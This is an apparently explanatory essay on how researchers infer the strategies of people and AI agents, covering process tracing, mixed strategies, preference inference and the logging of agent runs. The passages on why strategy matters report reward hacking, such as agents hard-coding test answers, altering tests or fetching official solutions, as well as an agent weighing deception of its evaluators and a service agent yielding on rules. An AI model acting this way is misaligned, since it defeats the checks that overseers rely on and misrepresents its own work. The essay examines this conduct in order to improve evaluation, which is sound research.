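# Eliciting Strategies from AI Systems and Humans: Why It Is Hard, and How Visualisation and Comparison with Experts Help

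## What a strategy is, and why anyone needs to find it out

Strategy elicitation means finding out how a person or an AI system carries out a task when the result alone does not show it. Suppose two negotiators win the same discount for a client. One listens for what the other side values and persuades them, while the other makes threats. Anyone who saw only the signed contracts would rate the two equally and could not tell which of them the supplier would agree to meet again. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) open *Position* with this pair to argue that researchers should study AI agents as psychologists study people and ethologists study animals, by watching what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting the response.

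A *strategy* is the method by which a *solver*, the person or AI system under study, chooses its steps toward a goal. It must be stated so that it can be used to predict what the solver would do in new cases. The *outcome* is what the solver ends with, such as an answer, a score or a finished product. If a buyer negotiates a discount from a supplier, the discount is the outcome, and persuasion and intimidation are strategies that could have produced it. "She talked them round" describes only that meeting, whereas we can use "She looks for something both sides want and offers that first" to predict what she will try with the next supplier. Researchers use the term *equifinality*, borrowed from developmental biology, for cases where different methods lead to the same outcome.

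Psychologists often use a looser definition. *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection* (Taillan, Ardiale and colleagues, 2015) uses the usual one, "a procedure or a set of procedures" for reaching a goal, and the definition on LearnLab, a wiki about the science of learning, is broad enough to include guessing. There is an old dispute over whether a strategy has to be deliberate, since experts make with hardly a thought the same moves that beginners have to plan. Requiring only that a strategy predict behaviour avoids this dispute, because a habit can predict behaviour as well as a plan can. It also lets us describe an AI system's strategy without deciding whether the system intends anything.

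### Goal, trace, policy and skill

Suppose two cooks each serve roast chicken, potatoes and beans at seven, and the guests cannot tell the dinners apart. One cook counts back from seven and writes down when each dish has to start cooking. The other starts early, looks and tastes, and adjusts the heat so that the dishes cook in step. They share a *goal*, dinner at seven, but differ in strategy. The difference would show if the guests rang at four to say they were coming at eight. The first cook would move every start time an hour later, while the second might well have the chicken in already and turn the oven down. A change like this, made deliberately to test whether someone is using a proposed strategy, is a *perturbation*.

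A film of one evening in the kitchen is a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A *state* is the situation at one moment, described by the features the researcher chose to record, such as what is on the hob, how hot the oven is and what the clock shows. The choice of features matters because without the clock, the first cook's moves look arbitrary.

A *policy* is the complete rule that gives an agent's action in every state. For noughts and crosses, it could be a table with one move for each board position. But backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and a cook's policy would have to cover power cuts, missing salt and cut fingers, so nobody could read policies this large all the way through. Game theorists call this complete rule a "strategy", but psychologists use the word for something much shorter, which keeps what matters most for predicting the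 agent's actions and will be wrong in some states.

*Skill* is how well the solver carries out a step. The second cook may chop twice as fast as the first and still have the worse method. Strategy and skill are easier to separate in arithmetic, which Taillan and colleagues used in their experiment. They asked students to estimate products such as 54 × 78 by rounding both numbers up (60 × 80 = 4,800) or both down (50 × 70 = 3,500). The true product is 4,212, so rounding up is closer here. In one condition the students chose the direction themselves. In another an arrow told them which way to round, so any difference in speed between the two directions had to come from execution. Students took longer to round up, the harder procedure. The researchers excluded four of their 22 participants for doing the task badly, including two who had rounded down on every problem. Those two may have multiplied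 well, but they stuck to one strategy on a task that called for two.

*Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* further divides strategy use into four parts, which a test score mixes together: which strategies a person has available, how often they use each one, how well they execute it, and how they choose one for a given problem.

### Open-ended tasks

A sum worked in columns has one right answer and a prescribed sequence of steps, in which the pupil adds the units, carries, and adds the tens, so there is little to find out about how a careful pupil did it. An *open-ended task* has many acceptable results, or many routes to a result, and no single correct sequence of steps.

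Web page design is an example. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 work tasks to hired professionals and four AI agents. One task was to design a company's landing page, the first page a visitor to its website sees. The agent framework OpenHands, running the model GPT-4o, drew the page with a basic image-drawing library. The same framework running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the page in HTML, the language of web pages. ChatGPT Agent used an image generator, and Manus used a program built for the job. People typically design web pages with visual tools. Some of these differences affected the finished pages. Two of the three human designers made pages that adapt to phones and tablets, while every agent's page suited only a laptop. Newer agents may well work differently.

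Tasks vary in how much choice of strategy they allow. A multiplication problem has only one right answer, but a pupil who has to estimate it mentally can use several strategies, which is why psychologists have learned so much about strategies from arithmetic.

### Three kinds of solver, and what each leaves on record

People are the first kind of solver, and most methods for finding out a strategy began with them. The second kind is the game-playing agent that learns by *reinforcement learning*. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward over the long run. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, is the best-known case. The third kind is the *language-model agent*, a language model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. *Log analysis is necessary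 for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes text that triggers a tool and the result becomes input for the next step, until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit.

| Solver | Actions | Words | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Keystrokes, clicks, moves, film | Verbal reports | Brain imaging |
| Game-playing agent | Every move and position | Usually none | Every value in the network |
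| Language-model agent | Tool calls, their results, changed files | Chain of thought, answers to questions | Every value, for those with access to the model itself |

A *verbal report* is what a solver says about its own method, during the task or afterwards. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. Kirgis and colleagues value this text because signs of intent often appear in it before the model acts. However, the text may not match the process that produced the answer.

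Internal activity differs most between people and machines. Taillan and colleagues scanned their students' brains and found more activity in several regions, mainly frontal ones, when students had to select a rounding strategy than when they only executed one. That comparison averages over blocks of problems and 18 people, so it reveals little about how one student approached one problem. In an AI system, a researcher can read every number and can also make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the internal activity, to test whether the output changes as predicted. The numbers are hard to interpret, but it can be done at least in part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond what human players knew.

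### Newell's formula

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) argued that to predict what a person will do, one must know the person's goals, the structure of the task environment, and the invariant structure of the person's processing mechanisms. Together these leave a small set of methods that the person could be using. Once the experimenter has determined which one it is, they can predict the person's behaviour. Newell held that prediction is impossible without knowing the method, and he made knowing it the experimenter's first duty.

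In the kitchen, the goal is to serve dinner at seven, and the environment is one oven and four burners. The fixed structure includes the cook's limited memory, which can hold only a few timings at once. So the cook writes the timings down or judges by eye when to do each step. Hardly anyone could memorise forty timings to the minute, so that strategy is ruled out.

When applied to AI systems, the formula has a gap in its third term, the processing limits. A program can easily handle forty timings but may be unable to look into the oven. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, but had trouble reading scanned bills that any office worker can read. A researcher who fills in the processing limits from experience with people will therefore draw up the wrong list of candidate methods. The first term, the goal, also needs care, because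 an agent may be instructed to do what the user wants but behave in a way that serves something else, such as getting past an automatic check.

Newell also warned that the same person may use radically different methods for the same task, depending on the goal, background knowledge and small details of the payoff. This applies to every kind of solver, so we can't assume that a strategy found under one set of conditions holds under others until someone tests it there.

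### Who needs to know, and for what

One could reply that a good dinner is a good dinner. For someone who only wants to eat tonight, that is right. The case for looking further rests on prediction, and Cherep and colleagues make it with three invented pairs of agents that score the same:

- **Debugging.** Both agents' repairs pass all the tests. One agent has written in special answers for the cases tested, and the other has fixed the underlying fault.
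- **Shopping.** Both agents recommend products that the customer buys. One goes by high ratings whatever the customer likes, and the other works out the customer's preferences.
- **Customer service.** Both agents leave the customer satisfied. One asks questions and solves the problem, and the other hands out a refund at once, which may teach customers to complain.

They also state the point formally. Let M be the metric, φ (phi) a property that matters, such as strategy, and A and B two policies. If M(A) = M(B) while φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test is another function, computed from traces, that must take different values for A and B whenever φ does. It might use a *process measure*, a number that describes how a task was done rather than how well. For the service agents, they suggest the number of turns in the conversation as complaints get harder. If that number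 never changes, the agent is probably following a script. The definition is demanding, since a test can separate two strategies only if they leave different traces. The debugging pair is a weaker example than the other two, because anyone who reads the finished code can see the difference.

Safety evaluators have the most pressing need to find out an agent's strategy, because they must judge from a test how it will behave elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the repair from the project's own history, and that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. Their case study used a simulated airline service desk and scored agents by the share of tasks they got right on all five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the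 same, but when the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline, though the ratio is imprecise because there were only 13 such tasks.

Newer models show the same kind of gap. In the results of *AgentCompass* (2026), a system for testing agents, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on a software repair benchmark. It also had roughly 30% more samples with suspected reward hacking, such as altering the tests or fetching the official solution. The analysis counted any action that looked like hacking, whether or not it had produced the success. These figures don't show that GLM-5.2 is the worse programmer, but they do mean we can't assume its 12-point lead reflects better programming.

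Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that "a win is a win" by separating evaluation from use. A benchmark is meant to predict how a system will perform, and a success that depends on a shortcut may vanish after a small change in the setting. Cherep and colleagues add that this is a claim about knowledge and leaves open the moral question of whether ends justify means. Both answers seem sound, but reading traces takes time and money that could have gone to more test runs.

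Teachers face a milder form of this problem. A student may get a wrong answer by choosing a bad strategy or by making mistakes while carrying out a good one, and these errors need different lessons. For example, more practice at multiplying would not fix a student's estimates if they are wrong because the student always rounds down.

The same distinction applies to the design of tools. Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how a person had done a task the agent had failed, copying figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. The agent then went through the bills one by one and got the task right. On another task, the agent had got stuck navigating to the files. The human procedure did not help there, probably because the agent already had the strategy but could not carry out a step. These are single demonstrations, but a designer who cannot tell the two failures apart will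 not know whether to supply better instructions or better tools.

Finally, some people want to learn from a system that outperforms them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can. Its 1,155 participants collected points by making ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, in order to reach links worth 400 points each. Only one of the 600 participants in human-only groups discovered this strategy, while a reinforcement-learning agent found it in under five minutes of training. The researchers placed such agents in the first generation of 15 other groups and let each later generation learn by watching and copying players from the one before. In nine of these groups, people used the strategy in every later generation,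 after the agents had gone, and about 30% to 50% of participants in each generation could describe it in writing.

The task was designed so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to copy. Real discoveries are seldom so easy to copy. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not so far given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, so biologists have its predictions without its strategy. Chess is an intermediate case. Four top grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrated concepts from the network, but only after Schut and colleagues had extracted those concepts.

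### The order of work

A researcher usually starts by choosing a task on which different strategies would lead to different behaviour, and deciding what to record. For the cooks, that means filming the kitchen with the clock in view. The researcher then asks the cook how the dinner came about, and treats the answer as one more piece of evidence. Drawing one evening as a timeline shows where the cook had a decision to make, and comparing the timelines of thirty evenings shows which decisions recur. The researcher sorts the evenings into groups and describes each in a sentence or two, such as "counts back from the serving time". A professional chef can say whether a method is standard in the trade or new to it. To test the descriptions, the researcher has someone ring at four to say that the guests are coming at eight, and watches what the cook does.

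## Why behaviour does not settle which strategy was used

A film of thirty evenings in the kitchen shows everything the cook did, but the researcher still has to infer the strategy. Several strategies may fit the same film, and the cook may not have used the same one every night. Psychologists ran into most of these problems when studying people, long before language models existed.

### Equal outcomes from different methods

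Cherep and colleagues had to invent their pairs of agents with equal scores. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for real pairs by giving people and AI agents the same 30 short tasks, most from cognitive psychology. In one, the solver names the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. In another, the solver draws ten cards from four decks that differ in risk. No task took more than ten trials or a minute. The researchers kept data from 97 people and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the whole set 50 times each. The models worked on the same web pages as the people. They received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as the coordinates of a click, which a program carried out.

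For each task, the researchers picked one outcome, such as accuracy or points, and several process measures from the psychological literature. For the card decks, the process measures included how often the solver stayed with a deck after winning and how often the solver left it after losing. On 13 of the 30 tasks, people and agents had statistically indistinguishable outcomes, and the typical gap was under a tenth of a standard deviation.

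They then trained a classifier for each task to score how human a run looks, and tested it on runs it had not seen. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen human run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen agent run, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 tasks with equal outcomes, classifiers given only the outcomes averaged an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Classifiers given the process measures averaged 0.88, about the same as on the other 17 tasks (0.87). For example, people and agents were equally good at picking out the right pictures in a CAPTCHA, but they clicked through the grid in different orders.

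I would not read the 0.88 as a measure of how much the strategies differed.

A classifier can separate two groups without anyone knowing what strategy either group used. Some of the differences may come from the equipment, since a model that sees still screenshots and outputs coordinates will click differently from a person using a mouse, even if both search the screen in the same way. Many of the process measures are also accuracies on a subset of trials, such as those where the word and its ink colour conflict, and these are closer to a finer-grained score than to a record of method. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines. Newer models may also behave differently from those tested.

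The tasks also suit this approach unusually well because psychologists have spent decades working out what to measure in them, which nobody has done for designing a landing page. Longer tasks leave more room for methods to differ, so different methods probably produce equal outcomes there too, but the study doesn't show how often this happens or which measures would reveal it.

Equal process measures can also mislead. In a second experiment, Rmus and colleagues trained open-weight models on three of the tasks to match the human averages on chosen process measures. A classifier labelled 66% of these models' runs as human, compared with 42% for models trained only to imitate people's individual choices and at most 20% for off-the-shelf models. The 66% fell to 39% when the researchers trained the models on some measures and classified the runs by others from the same task, and to 20% when they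 tested the models on a different task. The models had apparently learned to reproduce the measures without learning whatever produces them in people.

A researcher should suspect different methods when solvers with the same score form separate clusters on another measure, such as the order of their steps. Finding no clusters is weaker evidence that the solvers share a method, because the researcher may have measured the wrong thing.

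### Goals and methods trade off

The same behaviour can come from a sensible method for pursuing one goal or a terrible method for pursuing another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. They divide an agent into a *reward function* R, which scores how much the agent values each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the agent's policy, p(R) = π. The observer sees π and wants to work out p and R.

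Suppose a man can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three accounts fit:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes what he values most | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes what he values least | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever he values | Tea |

Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Watching the man for another year would not help, because all three accounts fit even if the observer knows what he does in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. But a host who wants to please him needs to know which account is right, because if it is the second, the host should bring coffee.

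Preferring the simplest account would probably favour the strange accounts over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. All three accounts in the table come close to that minimum. The third, for instance, needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

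Preferring the simpler account also doesn't help us choose between an account and its mirror image, in which the reward's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back, because the two reversals add almost nothing to the program. This part of the argument is proved for programming languages in which such operations are short. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence about human biases.

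Someone who only wants to predict the man's breakfast can use any of the three accounts. The choice matters when a researcher has seen only part of a policy, as is usual, and uses a supposed goal to predict the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, but went round in circles, crashing as it collected points. A viewer who assumes that its goal was to finish will think it plans badly and expect it to do badly elsewhere, while one who knows that its training rewarded points will think it competent and expect it to find other ways of collecting them.

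Choosing between explanations of behaviour requires knowledge of that kind. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will narrow the choice. A common one is that people choose somewhat randomly but favour better options, with the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, if the man takes tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the other, tea must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to him than coffee. The assumption also rules out the perverse planner from the start.

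The assumption that people make only random errors in pursuing what they want can be wrong, because some errors are consistent. Under that assumption, someone who puts off a tax return every evening until they are fined would appear to want the fine. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. Researchers should state whichever assumption they make so that others can dispute it. An account of someone's goal is suspect if it fits the behaviour only because the researcher counts every contrary action as a mistake.

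### Solvers mix methods

Newell told experimenters to know the method the subject is using and to "never average over methods." He warned that averaging gives "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity".

In a hypothetical group of ten learners, each scores 0% on a task until they find the solution and 100% from then on. One learner finds it on each of ten trials, so the mean score rises steadily from 10% on trial 1 to 100% on trial 10. This looks like gradual improvement, although no learner ever scores between 0% and 100%. Ten learners who each improved by ten points a trial, from 10% to 100%, would produce the same means. But their individual scores would differ. On trial 5, five of the sudden learners would score 0% and five would score 100%, while the gradual learners would all score 50%.

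This happens in real data too. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1953 experiment in which rats learned to tell bright from dark. Individual rats started improving abruptly and at different times, but their average performance rose smoothly from the outset. The chapter also gives the psychologist William Estes's rule for which curves keep their form when averaged. The average of several curves of the form y = a + bx + cx² has the same form, with the average values of a, b and c. The average of curves of the form y = a + be^(−cx) has a different form when c differs between people, so a formula that a researcher fits to the average may not describe how any individual learns.

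Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 individual learning curves, each with 500 measurements. A curve made of several pieces fitted the data better than a single smooth one, even after allowing for its extra complexity. Performance typically dipped where one piece met the next and then rose above its old level. One would expect this if people were switching to a better method they had not yet practised, though the curves can't show what the method was.

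Language models show a similar pattern in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting values split into successes and failures on some tasks. Mean accuracy therefore rose fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common result jumped. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten starting points for each of five model sizes, all small by current standards, and found that abilities appeared abruptly and at random times during training.

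Looking at solvers one at a time would fix all these cases, but it does not help when a single solver mixes methods. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, gives the best-known example. For 15 years psychologists had widely accepted the *min model*, according to which first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". The child counts up as many times as the smaller number, so solution times should rise linearly with that number, and they did, both for groups and for individual children, in Europe and in North America.

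In a 1987 study, Siegler timed children and also had them report how they solved the problems. Averaged over all trials, the min model again fitted the times. But the children reported five strategies, most of them used at least three, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. When Siegler separated the trials by reported strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in times on trials where children said they had counted that way. On the other trials, it always explained less than 40%. The agreement between the reports and the times is also a good reason to believe the reports.

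A model that described about a third of the trials could fit the average of all of them, probably partly because the mix of strategies changed with the problem. Siegler found that children mostly recalled the answer when both numbers were small and counted from one when both were large. Recall is fast and counting from one is slow, so the average time would rise with the smaller number even if no child counted up from the larger number.

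Pooling can also make a good strategy look bad. The textbook chapter illustrates this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants did. Women had the higher admission rate in each of the four departments the chapter lists, but they had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In the same way, a strategy that solvers save for the hardest problems will have a poor overall success rate, even if it is the best one for those problems.

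When a researcher can't ask the solver, response times may still reveal a mixture of strategies. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* (van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn, 2014) describes a test for two strategies. Let f₁(t) and f₂(t) be the probability densities of a response at time t under each strategy, and let w be the share of trials on which the solver uses the first. The density for the mixture is then wf₁(t) + (1 − w)f₂(t). At a time where f₁ and f₂ are equal, w cancels out, so the curves for every mixture pass through the same point. *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* illustrates this with strategies whose response times average 700 and 500 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 200 and 100. If both follow a bell curve, they cross at about 624 milliseconds. The researcher compares conditions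 that change the mix, such as with and without instructions to hurry, and checks whether the curves cross at one point, though even a clear crossing would not reveal what the two strategies are.

### What open-ended tasks add

Estimating how often a solver uses a strategy can take many attempts. If the true share is 36%, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 90 independent attempts, and ten attempts leave a margin of about 30 points. A child can do dozens of sums in an afternoon, but a designer may take a week over one landing page. AI agents are easier to study in this respect because, although each run costs money, a researcher can start them from the same state repeatedly, while a person remembers the last attempt.

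Long runs are also hard to compare. If a run has 100 steps with three sensible actions at each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible runs, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so two runs will almost never match step for step. The researcher has to decide which differences to ignore, and that choice affects which strategies they find.

A solver's goal can change during a task. A designer may start out trying to impress the client, but an hour before the deadline may only be trying to finish. Anyone who assumes the goal stayed the same will mistake the designer's rushed work for carelessness. A sudden change in the solver's pace, or in what they check, is a reason to analyse the record before and after that point separately.

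Methods also change, sometimes because of the tasks the researcher sets. Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, gave 4- and 5-year-olds sums over about 30 sessions. At some point the researchers introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are laborious to count from one. Within two sessions, the children went from counting up from the larger number on 15% of the trials where they counted to doing so on 65%. They kept using this method when ordinary problems returned. Pooling all the sessions would hide this change and produce an average that fits no actual child.

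Finally, open-ended tasks have no agreed list of strategies. Even in arithmetic, the list grows as the problems get harder. Lemaire and Brun's *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* reports nine strategies for sums such as 34 + 68. A researcher who sorts landing-page designers into three categories chosen beforehand will find at most three strategies, even if the designers use more. The list is probably wrong if many runs fit no category, two people sort the same runs differently, or every new batch needs a new category.

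Newell complained that psychologists could go on proposing new methods to explain old results forever, because nothing limited the candidates. One of his remedies was to study a single complex task completely, and he cited Donald Dansereau's model of how people work out products such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau used separate small experiments to estimate how long the elementary steps took, rather than adjusting the times until the model fitted, so the model could turn out to be wrong. This would be much harder for landing pages, where it isn't clear what the elementary steps are.

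### True at one level of detail, false at another

Suppose one child adds by counting from one and another adds by counting up from the larger number. "Adds by counting" is true of both children, but it is too general to predict that 9 + 1 takes the first child ten counts and the second child one. "Counts up from the larger number" is specific enough to predict the second child's single count, but it is false of the first child.

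Likewise, saying that a cook counts back from seven predicts when the chicken goes into the oven, but it may not predict how the cook makes the gravy, which this cook thickens by eye, just as the other cook would. The same problem arises when comparing people with AI agents, since the two can agree on the main steps of a job and differ in how they carry out each one.

A description can also list the right operations but omit what determines which one comes next, which Newell called the *control structure*. He criticised the flow diagrams of his day for leaving it largely unspecified. "Chops, roasts, tastes and adjusts the heat" could be true of both cooks, even though one uses the clock to decide the next step and the other uses the look of the food.

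How detailed a description needs to be depends on what someone wants to predict. A guest who wants to know when to arrive can ignore the gravy, but an apprentice can't. A description is too coarse for its purpose if its errors follow a pattern. The cook may just be a little unreliable if dinner is occasionally a few minutes late, but if it is late only on evenings with gravy, the researcher should go back to the film and watch how the cook makes the gravy.

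## Choosing the task and recording what the solver does

A researcher can later review only what was recorded, so the recording needs planning, starting with the choice of task. The researcher can design a task in which different methods leave different traces, or record real work that would have happened anyway.

In a task built for the study, every solver starts from the same position, and the researcher can make steps that people usually do in their heads visible on the screen. But people may do things in the laboratory that they never do elsewhere. Recording real work avoids that problem, but two designers rarely get the same brief, and many of their decisions leave no mark on the finished page. Researchers can't build a task to distinguish between strategies until they know the candidates, so it usually makes sense to record some real work first and build a task once there are a few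 candidates.

### A game in which players pay to look

*Process tracing* means recording the steps a person takes toward a decision as well as the decision itself. A program called Mouselab did this for choices such as which apartment to rent. It hid the rents and sizes in a table until the person clicked on them, so the clicks showed what the person looked up and in what order.

Mouselab-MDP extends the idea to planning, where each choice affects which choices come next. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a series of choices.) Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, describe a version in which the player guides a spider through a web:

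1. The player sees a map of 12 locations around a starting point. The spider can first go left, up or right. It must then continue in that direction, and at the third step it turns left or right. This gives six routes with three stops each.
2. Every location hides a gain or loss of up to $48. The amounts vary least at the first stops and most at the last.
3. Clicking on a location reveals its amount, for a fee of $1. Players can click as often as they like, in any order.
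4. The player then moves the spider with the arrow keys, and earns the amounts along the route minus the fees.

The program records each click, what the click revealed, and the route taken. The method assumes that people click on a location when they would otherwise have imagined going there.

Suppose the map hides these amounts:

| First move | First stop | Second stop | End, turning left | End, turning right |
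|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | +4 | −24 | +24 |
| Up | +2 | −8 | +24 | −48 |
| Right | +4 | +8 | −24 | +48 |

Ann looks at the final destinations first. She clicks on all six, working down the table, and finds the +48 last. Ben searches step by step. He clicks on the three first stops, likes the +4, and clicks on the stop after it, then on the two final destinations beyond. Both go right and then turn right. Both clicked six times, so each earns 60 − 6 = $54.

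Only the order and position of their clicks show that they plan differently, but the difference can affect their earnings on other maps. If the −2 and the +4 changed places, Ann would take the same route as before and earn $48, while Ben would go left and earn $26.

The map has only six routes but about 1.3 billion possible click sequences, counting those that stop early, so the clicks can carry far more information than the route. Jain and colleagues listed 79 strategies that people may use in such games. Their program estimates which one a player most likely used on each trial, allowing for slips and for trials that fit no known strategy. In *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) later automated part of the work of finding and describing strategies.

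### Watching people discover a strategy

He and Lieder (2024) used the game in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* to test whether people could discover a strategy they were unlikely to know already. In their maze, exactly one branch began with a gain. One of its two ends held +50 points and the other −50. Each click deducted 1 point near the start, 3 in the middle and 30 at the ends.

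The best strategy was to click near the start until the player knew which branch began with a gain, and then spend 30 points to look at one of that branch's two ends. Whichever number appeared, the player knew where the +50 was. The last step therefore earned 50 − 30 = 20 points, whereas guessing between the two ends would earn nothing on average.

He and Lieder analysed 349 people, who each played 120 trials. The share using the best strategy rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% on the last. Some players clicked on every location early on, which cost them a great deal, and then abruptly switched to the best strategy. None of the learning models that He and Lieder tested reproduced these abrupt switches.

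The researchers knew what to count because they had designed the maze around one strategy and worked out in advance which clicks it required. They counted a player who found a good but slightly different method as not having discovered the strategy. He and Lieder also accept that their models may miss some of the intermediate strategies people used.

### Does paying to look change how people plan?

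Players of the game pay a fee to look at a destination, whereas people planning in real life can imagine one for free. The amounts that players uncover also stay on the screen, so they don't have to remember them. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) used the game with high and low fees to show that people learn to adjust how much they plan according to the fee. Frederick Callaway helped develop the game, but Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024), in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye-tracking*, call the click-to-reveal method "heavy-handed" and think it probably elicits different strategies from those people use in the real world.

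Their alternative uses an eye tracker. The player sees eleven locations arranged in a circle and joined by arrows, and each location shows its points only while the player looks at it. Looking is free, but the player has 15 seconds to plan and move. Before their first move, players looked at each location one step away 1.55 times on average, and at each location five steps away 0.26 times.

One reply to the objection is that planning outside the laboratory also takes time and effort, and much of it consists of looking things up on a map or in a calendar. There is also some direct evidence from Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), who had 78 students choose between pairs of gambles in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*. One group saw all the amounts and probabilities, another uncovered them by looking, and a third uncovered them with the mouse. The mouse group took longer,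 but all three groups moved between the pieces of information in similar patterns, mostly between an amount and its probability. However, their choices sometimes differed. For one type of gamble, 59% of those who uncovered the information by looking took the riskier option, compared with 39% of those who used the mouse. Uncovering information was free in this experiment, so it tested the effects of hiding the numbers and using a mouse, but not the effect of the fee.

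People also look at the end first when they don't have to pay to look. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* (Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that before people moved through a virtual maze, their gaze tended to sweep from the goal back to the start. Callaway and colleagues may have seen the opposite because the amounts in their task varied just as much near the start as at the end, so players had no special reason to begin at the end.

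Mouselab-MDP therefore seems well suited to comparing players who face the same fee, or one player early and late in practice. It provides much weaker evidence of how far ahead people plan when there is no fee. To check whether the fee affects the order of clicks, a researcher can run the task with two different fees. If players click less at the higher fee but in the same order, the order probably doesn't depend on the fee.

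### Recording real work

For a person working at a computer, the basic record is a video of the screen, with the time of every keystroke and click. Wang and colleagues, for example, recorded the screens of the professionals they hired. Saved versions of the files show what changed from hour to hour, which is hard to see on video. An eye tracker shows what the person read before acting. None of these captures a phone call or a sketch on paper. A person who knows their keystrokes are being recorded may also work more carefully than usual. Asking the person to think aloud can fill some of the gaps in the record.

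*HaPRL* (2026) kept a detailed log of people searching large images for the answers to 1,104 questions. The log contained the type and time of each event, the pointer's position, speed and acceleration, and any box the person drew to zoom in or select. It was too long and repetitive to compare with an AI agent's steps, so the researchers condensed it into rounds, each giving the region the person inspected and what they found there. They dropped pointer movements that stayed within a region but kept long pauses and changes of direction.

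For a language-model agent, the log should cover what the agent starts with, what it does and what it leaves behind:

- **Before the run:** the exact model and provider, the prompts, the available tools, any limits on time or steps, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.
- **During the run:** every tool call with its complete result, the chain of thought and the times.
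- **After the run:** the answer, the changed files and the score.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers to decide the purpose of the analysis first. A researcher needs the results of an agent's tests to find out whether it checks its work, but not to find out whether it finished.

The log should also include the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, but the seed does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely next word, but *ReFold* (2026) reports that two runs with the same settings diverged because the computer processes requests in batches, which can change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to repair a piece of software at temperature 0. They diverged early and ended in different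 strategies, only one of which succeeded. Researchers should save the whole run, since they may not be able to recreate it from the settings.

Even a complete log of this kind omits the model's internal activity and any option it considered but did not write down. Some providers show only a summary of the chain of thought. Kirgis and colleagues note that some agents pass work to sub-agents or follow several branches at once, and the main log may then contain only what the sub-agents reported back. Web pages can change or disappear, so the researcher should save a copy of what the agent saw.

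### Which features to keep

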